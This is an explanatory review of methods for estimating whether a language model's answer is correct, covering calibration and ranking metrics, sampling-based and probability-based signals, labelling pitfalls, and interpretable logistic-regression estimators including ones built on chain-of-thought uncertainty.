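# Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct: interpretable and opaque confidence estimators

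## What does it mean to predict whether an answer is correct?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers whether or not they are true. A confidence estimator is a second procedure that takes a question, usually with the model's answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. Some estimators are small statistical models with a few named inputs and a weight on each, so a person can read the whole model in one line. Others are neural networks, or classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, and nobody can read those directly. Comparing the two kinds requires understanding what an estimator predicts, how researchers score it, where the correctness labels come from, and what "readable" means.

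### The task and its uses

Call the language model under judgement the target model. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, give a definition that fits most of the field. A question q goes into the target model and an answer r comes out. A correctness label Y equals 1 if r is a correct response to q, and 0 otherwise. The estimator should approximate

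P(Y = 1 | question = q, answer = r).

Many popular methods return only what Mbacke and colleagues call a heuristic score, a number that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones but should not be read as a probability. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between relative confidence, which only has to rank answers correctly, and absolute confidence, where about 70% of the answers marked 70% should be right.

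The definition also conditions on one particular answer. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes the uncertainty of a question, meaning how widely the model's possible answers spread, from confidence in a single answer. Its example is the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. The answers spread across 2017 and 2018, but both are defensible because the game took place in February 2018 and belongs to the 2017 season.

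The simplest use of a confidence estimate is abstention, where the system withholds any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Another is to send doubtful answers to a person. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that many systems produce far too much text for people to check all of it, and that checking a random sample is unlikely to be enough where errors have serious consequences. The system can also ask for a new answer, or keep a cheap model's answer when it is probably correct according to the estimate and pay for a stronger model otherwise.

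These uses require different properties of a confidence score. A reviewer who has time to check fifty answers a day only needs to know which fifty are the most doubtful, so any score that ranks answers well is enough. But if a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a check, it is worth checking every answer with more than a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. That rule only works if about 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct.

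### Ranking and calibration

Each of these two demands has its own family of measures, and a small example shows how much their results can differ. The second column below gives the confidences for six answers, three right and three wrong.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Rescaled confidence | Error rate if the user keeps this answer and all above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | 0.75 | 0 |
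| B | 0.90 | yes | 0.70 | 0 |
| C | 0.80 | no | 0.55 | 1/3 |
| D | 0.70 | yes | 0.45 | 1/4 |
| E | 0.60 | no | 0.35 | 2/5 |
| F | 0.30 | no | 0.20 | 1/2 |

The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Three right and three wrong answers make nine pairs. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except D against C, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

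That is a good ranking, but as probabilities the numbers are poor. The mean confidence is 0.71 and only half of the answers are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this kind of fault. It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

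With two bins split at 0.5, F is alone in the lower bin, with a gap of 0.3. The other five have a mean confidence of 0.79 and an accuracy of 0.6, a gap of 0.19. The average gap, weighted by bin size, is 0.21.

Now replace each confidence with the one in the fourth column. A, B and C average 0.67 and two of the three are right; D, E and F average 0.33 and one of the three is right. The ECE in the same two bins is zero. The order of the six answers has not changed, so the AUROC is still 8/9. (The choice of bins matters a great deal with so little data. Ten bins, most of them holding a single answer or none, give an ECE of 0.36 before the change and 0.37 after it. Geng and colleagues list this sensitivity to bin width as a known drawback.)

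Recalibration means fitting a map from old scores to new ones on labelled examples, then applying it to fresh answers. Temperature scaling, the most common version, converts a confidence p to its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), divides by a single fitted number, and converts back. Mbacke and colleagues applied it to the confidence that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stated in its own answers to Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. ECE fell from 0.322 to 0.016, while AUROC necessarily stayed at 0.715. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, temperature scaling only reduced ECE from 0.325 to 0.183. A single temperature is limited because dividing the log-odds can move a score towards 0.5 but never past it.

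Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the labels, and it can merge neighbouring scores into ties. On the six answers above, it would give C and D the same value, 0.5, which would raise the AUROC slightly to 8.5/9. Apart from creating such ties, an order-preserving map cannot change a ranking. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, show that calibrated confidence can still miss predictable errors. Suppose that every answer gets a confidence of 0.8, that 80% of the answers are right, and that the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. ECE is then zero, even though anyone who noticed the confusion between units could predict every error.

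Dey and colleagues turn the example into a decomposition. Measure an estimator by its average squared error against the labels. After recalibration, that error has three parts:

squared error = noise + information the score hides + error in the map.

Noise is the error that no available input could predict. Recalibration can reduce only the error that comes from confidence not matching accuracy. If the original confidence in the minutes-and-hours case had been 0.9, changing it to 0.8 would lower the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16, and all of the remaining 0.16 would come from hidden information. Reducing it further requires another input, such as whether the question involves converting units. This is the basic reason to build estimators from several features.

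The last two measures come from selective prediction, in which the user keeps the most confident answers and rejects the rest. Coverage is the share kept, and risk is the error rate among them. The last column of the table gives the risk–coverage curve for the six answers. Risk is 0 at a coverage of one third, 1/4 at two thirds, and 1/2 if the user keeps everything. The accuracy–rejection curve plots the same information as accuracy against the share rejected. Accuracy rises from 1/2 to 3/5 to 3/4 as the user rejects F and then E. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the areas under the two curves as separate measures, but they add up to 100%. For one score on trivia questions, they are 22.5% and 77.5%. Both areas also depend on the target model's accuracy, since a random score gets a risk–coverage area equal to the model's overall error rate. AUROC does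 not have this dependence built in, which is one reason most papers report it first.

### The basic signals

An estimator needs something to go on, and a few signals recur throughout the literature, alone or as ingredients of something larger.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it assigns a probability to each. The probability of a whole answer is the product

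p(answer | question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × …

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73 and ten give 0.35, so a long answer looks more doubtful than a short one that means the same. Common remedies are to use the geometric mean (0.71 in the first example) or the lowest single probability (0.5). With either one, a correct answer can still score low because its wording is unusual. A high probability can even be a sign that the answer is wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 models that can answer directly or after writing out a chain of reasoning, with the same weights. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability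 went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong ones when it was on.

Sample agreement uses the fact that these models pick tokens partly at random. Ask the same question several times and compare the answers. In the simplest version, the score is the share of m extra samples that match the original answer exactly:

agreement = (number of samples identical to the answer) / m.

Lin and colleagues give an example where this fails. When asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, a model might answer "Olympia", then "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece", then "Corinth". If "Olympia" is the answer being judged, the agreement is 0 because neither of the other answers matches it, even though the second makes the same claim.

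Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning first. A smaller language model checks whether each answer in a pair implies the other, and if so the two go into one group. The score is then the entropy of the groups,

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × log P(group),

where P(group) is the share of answers in the group. Here the groups hold 2/3 and 1/3 of the answers, and the entropy is 0.64. Three unrelated answers would give 1.10 and three equivalent ones 0. The number belongs to the question, though, and "Olympia" and "Corinth" both inherit it.

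Agreement between samples is a poor sign of correctness when a model makes the same mistake every time. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the probability was 0.38 without reasoning and 0.51 with it. Reasoning raised the probability in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes. The paper also reports an earlier result by Tan and colleagues, who isolated questions on which all fifteen samples gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy detected those errors with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.88 for errors where the samples differed. Since models increasingly reason before they answer, this weakness probably matters more now than when researchers first proposed using agreement.

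One can also ask the target model how confident it is. Its answer, called verbalized confidence, is a probability such as "85%" or a phrase such as "most probably". This method takes little compute and needs only text. Its reliability varies a great deal with the questions. Mbacke and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.322 on Google queries but 0.021 on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

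P(True) is closely related to verbalized confidence, but it is a token probability rather than a number the model writes, such as "85%". The user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability that the model assigns to the token "True". Papers do not always distinguish the two names. Mbacke and colleagues, for example, label verbalized confidence "P_true".

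The crudest signal is answer length. In *U-Space* (2026), wrong answers came with longer reasoning on all four benchmarks, with a median length 1.33 to 4.79 times that of right answers. The two distributions overlap heavily, so the length of any single answer is weak evidence of whether it is right. Even so, Althoubi found that length alone reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark. How impressive that figure is depends on how the researchers decided which answers were right.

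### Where correctness labels come from

Researchers need thousands of answers marked right or wrong, but few projects can pay people to mark them. Where the answer is a number or a letter, a program can standardize the format and check for an exact match, as Althoubi did for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For code, researchers run the model's program against a set of tests. This is about as objective as labels get, although a faulty program can still pass if the tests miss the fault.

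Free-text answers are harder to grade. For years, the usual method was to count an answer as correct if its text overlap with a reference answer was above a threshold. ROUGE-L, a measure developed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order, then combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the shared sequence is one word, which is all of the reference but only a sixth of the answer, so the score is 0.29. A threshold of 0.3 would count this answer as wrong, but would count "In 1913" as right when the reference is "In 1912", because it scores 0.5. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the thresholds used in recent papers, which range from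 0.1 to 1.0 for ROUGE-L.

The newer method uses a judge model, a language model that sees the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) checked its judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, against two people on 400 short answers. The judge agreed with one person 98.8% of the time and with the other 96.2%, while the two people agreed with each other 97.5% of the time. For long answers, the study had the model break each response into separate claims, about 32 on average, and graded every claim against a Wikipedia article.

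*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L and a judge model with human marks on 200 answers. Agreement with the human marks was 0.14 for ROUGE-L and 0.72 for the judge, on a scale where 0 apparently means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures exaggerate the faults of both methods, because the sample deliberately included many answers on which they disagreed. The effect on estimators' results is clearer. On one model's answers to Google queries, perplexity, a score computed from the average log-probability of the tokens, had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with judge labels. That is a fall of 31% (the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the smaller number). Semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729 on the same answers. With another model and another set of questions, however, perplexity did slightly better with judge labels.

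Santilli and colleagues explain why relabelling can change the ranking of methods and not just lower all their scores. Label errors that are unrelated to the estimator push every AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. But if the errors depend on something that also affects the estimator, most obviously answer length, the estimator's score rises because it predicts the labelling errors. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, as in the Paris example, and the product of token probabilities gives long answers low confidence, so the two agree even when the long answers are correct. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone competed well with proper confidence estimators under overlap labels but came last when judge models supplied the labels.

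*The Illusion of Progress* also found that response length rivals elaborate detectors, but such results are suspect until we know how the answers were labeled. This objection doesn't apply to Althoubi's 0.965, because its labels come from an exact match between two numbers, which doesn't depend on the length of the reasoning.

Even harmless errors cost something. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, work out the case in which each label flips at random with probability p:

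measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

If one label in ten is wrong, an estimator with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.82, and even a perfect estimator cannot score above 0.90. These figures are exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common, and the drop is usually larger. For example, if 900 of 1,000 answers are right and a tenth of the labels in each group are flipped, the answers labeled wrong will include 90 that are wrong and 90 that are right. The measured AUROC of the same estimator then falls to about 0.70. Many estimators are now tested under similar conditions, because strong models answer most questions correctly.

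The choice of labelling rule can also make a method look better than it is, even by accident. When Ielanskyi and colleagues used an average over several judge models as their reference, the lowest token probability in an answer ranked among the top three methods 12.5% of the time. When they picked the labelling rule that suited this method best, the figure rose to 50%. They recommend averaging results over several judges, or using tasks such as code and mathematics where a program can check the answer. Santilli and colleagues also warn that if the same language model marks the answers and supplies the confidence, as it might with P(True), its blind spots affect both the labels and the confidence scores.

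### Two meanings of "black box"

The term "black box" is very common in papers on this subject, and it conflates two separate things. The first is access to the target model. Ou and colleagues call a method black-box if it needs only the target model's text output, and white-box if it needs token probabilities, internal activations or weights. By this definition, sample agreement and verbalized confidence are black-box signals, and P(True) is a white-box signal. The distinction matters in practice because many companies sell access only to a model's text.

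Estimators also differ in whether a person can read them, which is independent of the access they need to the language model. A logistic regression on sample agreement needs only text. If a token probability is added, it needs access to that probability too, but it is no harder to read. APRICOT, an estimator that Mbacke and colleagues use as a baseline, also needs only text, but it is harder to read because it feeds numerical encodings of the question and answer to a neural network. The title of Mbacke and colleagues' own paper refers to black-box language models, but the paper's estimators are among the more readable in the field.

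Readability itself has two parts. An estimator has inputs, or features, and a rule for combining them, and either can be obscure.

| | A person can read the rule | Nobody can read the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Features with a plain meaning** | Logistic regression on named features | Large random forest on named features |
| **Features without a plain meaning** | Linear probe on activations | Fine-tuned language model |

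Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. If one of the features is how often the answer changes when someone rewords the question, the sign and size of its weight show whether frequent changes raise or lower the estimated probability that the answer is correct, and how strongly.

A random forest can use the same features. It averages the output of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features. A person could follow one tree, but not several hundred deep ones together.

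A linear probe has the opposite problem. Its rule is the same as that of logistic regression, which *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) writes as

p = sigmoid(w · h + b),

but h is a hidden state, a list of typically thousands of numbers from inside the target model. Such probes can work well. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on a single hidden state, taken before the model had written any code, predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.657 for the length of the prompt alone. Anyone can print the weights of that probe. They say that the two-thousandth coordinate counts for a little and the next one against, and nobody knows what either coordinate stands for.

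In the last case, a fine-tuned language model takes the text of the question and answer as input, rather than a list of features, and passes that text through billions of weights.

Only the first of the four is readable in both respects, yet authors often call the linear probe and the random forest "interpretable" too. Mbacke and colleagues attribute "inherent interpretability" to both logistic regression and random forests. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) names linear probes as its "primary interpretability tool", and *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) calls probing "an interpretability research staple". For probes, at least, the term makes sense, because interpretability is also the name of the research field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, and a successful probe is evidence that the target model's activations contain certain information in a simple form. But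 that evidence doesn't explain to a user why a particular answer got a score of 0.3.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp even in the first corner. The logistic regression of Mbacke and colleagues uses uncertainty scores plus 44 numbers that describe how the target model did on the 20 most similar past questions. A sum with that many terms is hard to read in practice, although their fitting method pushes weights towards zero. Some easily understood features are also computed by opaque models. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how spread out the answers are once those with the same meaning are grouped together, but a neural network decides which answers mean the same.

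## How does a logistic regression on hand-built features estimate confidence?

In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues at IBM Research (2024) present an estimator whose features and rule are both readable. They put the same question to the target model in several slightly altered forms, measure how much the answers vary, and fit a logistic regression to those measurements. The method needs only the target model's text. The final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, but the target models date from 2023 or earlier: Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat, Google's Flan-UL2, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4, plus Pegasus and BART, two older summarization models.

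### Six ways to provoke a different answer

Ordinary sample agreement relies on the model's randomness to produce different answers. Pedapati and colleagues also change the prompt in ways that should not alter its meaning, on the theory that a reliable answer will stay the same.

| Strategy | What happens |
|---|---|
| Resampling | The prompt stays the same. The model answers once by always taking the most probable token, once by beam search (which tracks several candidate answers and returns the most probable), and three times by random sampling. |
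| Paraphrase | Translation software turns the text into French and back into English. |
| Sentence reordering | A program finds the sentences that contain names and shuffles up to five of them. |
| Repetition | One sentence that contains a name appears several times. |
| Stopword removal | Common words such as "the" and "are" disappear, but negations stay. |
| Splitting the response | The prompt stays the same. A program cuts the answer in two between sentences and checks whether the parts contradict each other. |

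If the question comes with a passage, the changes apply to the passage. In the paper's example, a passage about the Normans describes Normandy as a region of France, and the question is which country Normandy is in. The model answers "France" when a sentence is repeated, "Iceland" after the paraphrase, "Denmark" after the reordering and "Norway" after the stopwords are removed. Because the answers vary this much, none of them deserves much trust.

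A language-inference model classified the altered prompt as implied by the original in more than 99% of cases for each of the four strategies that change the text. The check did not test whether the altered prompt implied the original, so a paraphrase that dropped the sentence containing the answer would also pass.

Some strategies have no effect on some datasets. Splitting needs an answer of at least two sentences, but most of the question-answering prompts called for fewer than five words. When there is no passage, the changes apply to the question, which is usually one sentence. Reordering one sentence does nothing, so on those datasets the "reordering" features probably just reflect more resampling.

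### From answers to a probability

Each of the first five strategies yields five answers, and each set of five yields two features. One is the number of meaning groups, found as for semantic entropy. The other is the mean text overlap between pairs of answers, measured with ROUGE. Splitting the response adds an eleventh feature, the highest probability of contradiction between any two parts.

The labels also come from ROUGE. An answer counts as correct if its overlap with the reference answer is above 0.3, so strictly speaking, the estimator predicts whether an answer will share enough words with the reference.

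With a weight w for each feature x and a constant b, the logistic regression is:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The total z, called the logit, is the log-odds of a correct answer. Suppose there are only two features, the number of meaning groups k and the mean overlap s, and that the fitted rule is

z = 0.5 − 0.8(k − 1) + 3(s − 0.5).

These weights are invented for illustration. If all five answers mean the same thing and mostly use the same words, k = 1 and s = 0.9. The logit is 0.5 − 0 + 1.2 = 1.7, and the probability is about 0.85. If the answers fall into four groups with an overlap of 0.3, the logit is 0.5 − 2.4 − 0.6 = −2.5, and the probability is about 0.08. If they fall into two groups with an overlap of 0.6, the logit is 0, and the probability is 0.5.

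A person can also read the effect of each feature from the rule. Each additional meaning group multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.8), or about 0.45, whatever the overlap. The change in probability depends on the starting probability. A second group lowers it from 0.85 to 0.71, while a fifth lowers it from 0.08 to 0.04.

To find the weights, the computer minimizes the log loss on the labelled examples. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss is

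−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

averaged over the examples. The 0.85 above costs 0.17 if the answer turns out to be right and 1.87 if it is wrong, so the fit punishes confident mistakes heavily. The loss also has a useful side effect. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to b is zero, and that derivative is the mean of p − y. The average confidence on the training examples therefore equals the share of them that are correct. This doesn't guarantee that answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time, but it does remove general overconfidence, provided that new questions resemble the old ones.

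Pedapati and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each combination of dataset and target model. They trained each regression on 1,000 labelled examples and tested it on the rest of the dataset, which was between about 3,000 and 9,600 examples.

### Results on matching data

The table gives the best baseline's AUROC, then the logistic regression's. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test what a model learned in training, while SQuAD and CoQA supply a passage that contains the answer.

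| | Llama-2-13b | Flan-UL2 | Mistral-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Natural Questions | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 0.78 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.93 |
| SQuAD | 0.74 → 0.83 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.70 → 0.84 | 0.86 → 0.91 |
| CoQA | 0.78 → 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.87 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

The seven baselines include semantic entropy, verbalized confidence averaged over five attempts, and three scores from Lin and colleagues that summarize how similar the sampled answers are. The regression beats the best baseline in each of the sixteen cases, by 0.07 on average. (The paper's text gives the lead on TriviaQA with Llama as 11 points, but its table gives 9.) The lead averages 0.10 for Llama. It is smallest for GPT-4, the strongest target model, where it averages under 0.04 and verbalized confidence was already the best baseline on all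 four datasets.

The regression also looks well calibrated. Its ECE is between 0.01 and 0.06 on these sixteen combinations, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for the best baseline in each case. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because most of the baselines were not designed to be probabilities. For example, the number of meaning groups must be converted to a probability before anyone can compute its ECE. Mbacke and colleagues leave such scores out of their ECE comparison for this reason.

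For summaries written by Pegasus, the regression reaches an AUROC of 0.77 on one set of news articles and 0.73 on another, slightly ahead of the baselines. For BART it gets 0.57 on both, not far from guessing, and simply measuring the text overlap between resampled summaries does a little better, at 0.60 and 0.59. The regression's ECE for BART is 0.19 and 0.20. Weak features can't explain errors this large, because an estimator that ignored the features and always returned the accuracy on the 1,000 training examples should have an ECE of only a few hundredths. Something else, perhaps a reweighting of right and wrong examples during training, must have shifted the probabilities.

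One of the paper's most striking numbers also deserves suspicion. On SQuAD with Llama, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve is 0.68, against 0.37 for the best baseline. A random score has an area equal to the target model's accuracy, and several of the baselines, which rank better than chance, have areas of about 0.3, so the accuracy is probably no higher than that. If a share a of the answers is correct, even a perfect ranking has an area of only

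a × (1 − log a),

which is 0.66 for a = 0.3. An estimator with an AUROC of 0.83 should fall well short of the perfect ranking, not exceed it. Either the two figures come from different sets of answers or one of them is wrong. The AUROC results look more plausible.

The method doesn't need all 1,000 labels. With 250, the average AUROC over the sixteen question-answering cases is 0.85, compared with 0.86 for 500 and 0.88 for 1,000, and the regression beats the best baseline in thirteen cases and ties in two. Some of the later gains are surprisingly large for a model with eleven weights, which should change little after 500 labels. On Natural Questions with Flan-UL2, AUROC rises from 0.87 to 0.93 between 500 and 1,000 labels. Using three answers per strategy instead of five lowers AUROC by at most 0.03.

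Pedapati and colleagues also list the features with the largest weights, and the lists depend much more on the dataset than on the target model:

- On TriviaQA and CoQA, the overlap between resampled answers comes first for all four models.
- On SQuAD, the overlap after sentence reordering comes first for all four. For three of them, the only other feature with any noticeable weight is the number of meaning groups after repetition. Flan-UL2 has no other feature at all.
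- On Natural Questions, the overlap after paraphrase leads for three models, and for Flan-UL2 it is the number of meaning groups after stopword removal.
- On the summaries, resampling leads for Pegasus and stopword removal for BART.

This is plausible, since a passage contains text that can be reordered. Because of the shared lists, Pedapati and colleagues also tried each regression on the other target models, with fair success. However, a weight's size depends on the units of its feature, so such a ranking does not by itself explain the confidence estimate. In the invented rule above, the weight of 3 on overlap is almost four times the weight on meaning groups, but going from one group to five changes the logit by 3.2, slightly more than the whole range of overlap does.

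### How much of the gain comes from the labels?

The comparison with the baselines is unequal. The regression uses 25 answers per question, five for each of the five strategies that query the model, while the baselines normally use far fewer. Unlike the baselines, which use no labelled examples, the regression also learns from 1,000 of them.

Pedapati and colleagues checked the first difference by repeating the comparison with equal numbers of queries. No baseline's AUROC changed by more than 0.01, and most stayed the same to two decimal places. Extra ordinary queries therefore don't explain the gain.

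There is no similar check for the labels. A simple one would be to fit a logistic regression to the seven baseline scores, using the same 1,000 labels, and measure how much of the gap closes. As with recalibration, fitting a logistic regression to a single score cannot change how answers are ranked, except to reverse the order. Labels make it possible to select good features, combine several, or, with a more flexible classifier, change the shape of the relationship between the features and confidence.

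*SIMBA UQ* (Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest substitute. It sampled 30 answers per question and measured the word overlap between every pair. One score is an answer's mean overlap with the others, which needs no labels. Another uses the same overlaps as features for a random forest trained on half of the data.

| Task | How they labelled answers | Target model | AUROC without labels | AUROC with labels |
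|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage (CoQA) | ROUGE-L threshold | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| | | Granite 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Summaries of chats (SamSum) | ROUGE-L threshold | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| | | Granite 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Database queries (Spider) | Running the query | Codellama 34B | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| | | Granite 34B Code | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The gains run from 0.01 to 0.24, so supervision alone can add more than the entire lead that Pedapati and colleagues report. Supervision can help even without a large classifier. A Bayesian formula with five fitted numbers, which compares how typical each overlap is of right and wrong answers, reached 0.90 and 0.95 on CoQA, though it added nothing on the other two tasks.

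Mbacke and colleagues' results suggest a smaller effect. Across fifteen combinations of dataset and model, the AUROC of their logistic regression ranges from about 0.04 below the best single score to 0.07 above it, with an average gain of 0.02. That average gain is less than a third of the average lead in Pedapati and colleagues' table, even though Mbacke and colleagues' regression also used the target model's record on similar questions. The comparison is only rough because the target models and datasets differ.

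On SQuAD, by contrast, varying the prompt seems to be valuable in itself for Flan-UL2. The only feature with noticeable weight there is the overlap between answers to passages with reordered sentences, so the regression ranks answers exactly as that feature does, and anyone could have used the feature without fitting anything. It has an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the overlap between ordinary resampled answers. The regression used labels to choose the feature, but the gain of 0.10 comes from reordering the sentences.

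Labels can also help in a less welcome way, because an estimator trained on ROUGE labels can learn to predict ROUGE's mistakes, which an unsupervised score can match only by accident. In the table above, labels add 0.12 on average where text overlap decides correctness, and less than 0.03 where running the query decides it. Six results on three very different tasks can't settle the matter, but we would expect this pattern if part of the gain came from learning the labelling mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* also found a correlation of only 0.55 between AUROCs measured with ROUGE and those measured with a judge model, for various unsupervised detectors on one target model's answers, so an estimator that leads under one labelling rule may not lead under the other.

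Pedapati and colleagues' experiments use short answers, which makes it less likely that a correct answer is marked wrong. If the reference is one word and the model keeps to four words or fewer, any answer that contains the reference scores at least 0.4 and passes. Wrong answers can still pass too, such as "In 1913" when the reference is "In 1912". For the summaries, Pedapati and colleagues repeated the tests using GPT-4 to judge how similar each summary was to the reference. The regression kept its small lead for Pegasus (0.81 against 0.77, and 0.79 against 0.75) and still had no lead for BART. They did not recheck the sixteen question-answering results this way, although most of the regression's gain is there.

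Labels probably account for a substantial part of the 0.07 lead, and the altered prompts probably account for much of the rest when the prompt includes a passage to alter. Labels may account for even more of the improvement in ECE, since simple recalibration can reduce ECE considerably.

### Reading the uncertainty of a chain of thought

The features so far treat the target model's answer as a single piece of text. Some models write out their reasoning first, producing hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the uncertainty of each token can also be used to build features. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) describes each reasoning trace by 30 numbers with plain names and fits a logistic regression to them. The method requires white-box access.

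They begin with three measures of uncertainty at every token:

- **Distributional uncertainty** is the entropy of the model's probabilities over all possible next tokens.
- **Committal uncertainty** is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the token in question. It is 0.0475 for p = 0.95 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Two tokens tied at 0.5 give maximal committal uncertainty but an entropy of only one bit.
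- **Epistemic uncertainty** estimates how much p would vary if the model had learned slightly different weights. It equals the squared length of the gradient of p with respect to all the model's parameters, so it costs a backward pass through the network at every token.

Each of the three measures is calculated twice, once for the next token of the trace and once for the final answer, given the trace up to that point. This gives six series per trace. Five features summarize each series: its means over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and r², which measures how closely the series follows that line.

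The target models are small, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They answer grade-school math problems from GSM8K and short logic puzzles from ProntoQA. On GSM8K, logistic regression reached AUROCs between 0.727 and 0.807. On ProntoQA, it reached 0.799 for the largest model but only 0.519 and 0.550 for two of the smaller ones, which is close to guessing.

Grünefeld and colleagues also trained gradient boosting on the same features. This method adds up many small decision trees and can represent interactions between features that a weighted sum cannot. Logistic regression, the more interpretable of the two, did better in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, by 0.03 on average over all ten. Most of the individual differences are smaller than the variation between test folds, and the boosted trees used one fixed configuration, so the result doesn't prove that the features never interact.

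The regression would have performed nearly as well with far fewer than 30 features. Removing the final-answer series, which require a second pass through the network at each token, lowers its AUROC by at most 0.022 on either task. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the five features from a single series, the epistemic uncertainty of the trace, reached 0.778 on GSM8K, compared with 0.783 for all 30.

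The estimator can also run before the trace is complete. On GSM8K, the best AUROC from the first 300 tokens was 0.801, almost the same as the best result on full traces, and AUROC rises steadily for all five models as more of the trace becomes available. A system could use this to abandon a bad attempt and start another. But 300 tokens may be most of an ordinary model's answer to a grade-school problem, while a reasoning model can write thousands.

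Incorrect traces mostly have higher uncertainty throughout, and it falls less as they go on. Linearity is harder to interpret. According to the paper's abstract, uncertainty declines more steeply and less linearly in correct traces, but according to its discussion section, a steeper, more linear slope is associated with incorrect ones. The detailed results suggest that the direction of the relationship depends on the target model, with correct traces more linear in Llama 3.1 and incorrect traces more linear in the reasoning models.

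There is also a small dispute over whether the shape of a trace helps much in predicting correctness once its level is known. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, stopped a model after each reasoning step, sampled five quick answers, and calculated their entropy. On 300 GSM8K problems, chains in which this entropy never rose led to the right answer 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for other chains. The total fall in entropy had no significant correlation with correctness. Zhao concluded that it matters whether uncertainty falls at every step, but not how far it falls. However, ranking the chains by length, shortest first, or by entropy after the last step gave almost the same area under the risk–coverage curve (0.310 and 0.313, respectively) as this test of shape (0.311).

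Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered analysis of four models on all of GSM8K and MATH-500. The effect of shape held up. With Zhao's original model, the accuracy gap was 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500, near Zhao's full-scale figures of 11.5 and 33.3. The claim about the total fall did not hold in general, since the total fall had a correlation of 0.41 with correctness on MATH-500. The entropy after the last step alone had a higher AUROC than the yes-or-no test of shape in all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

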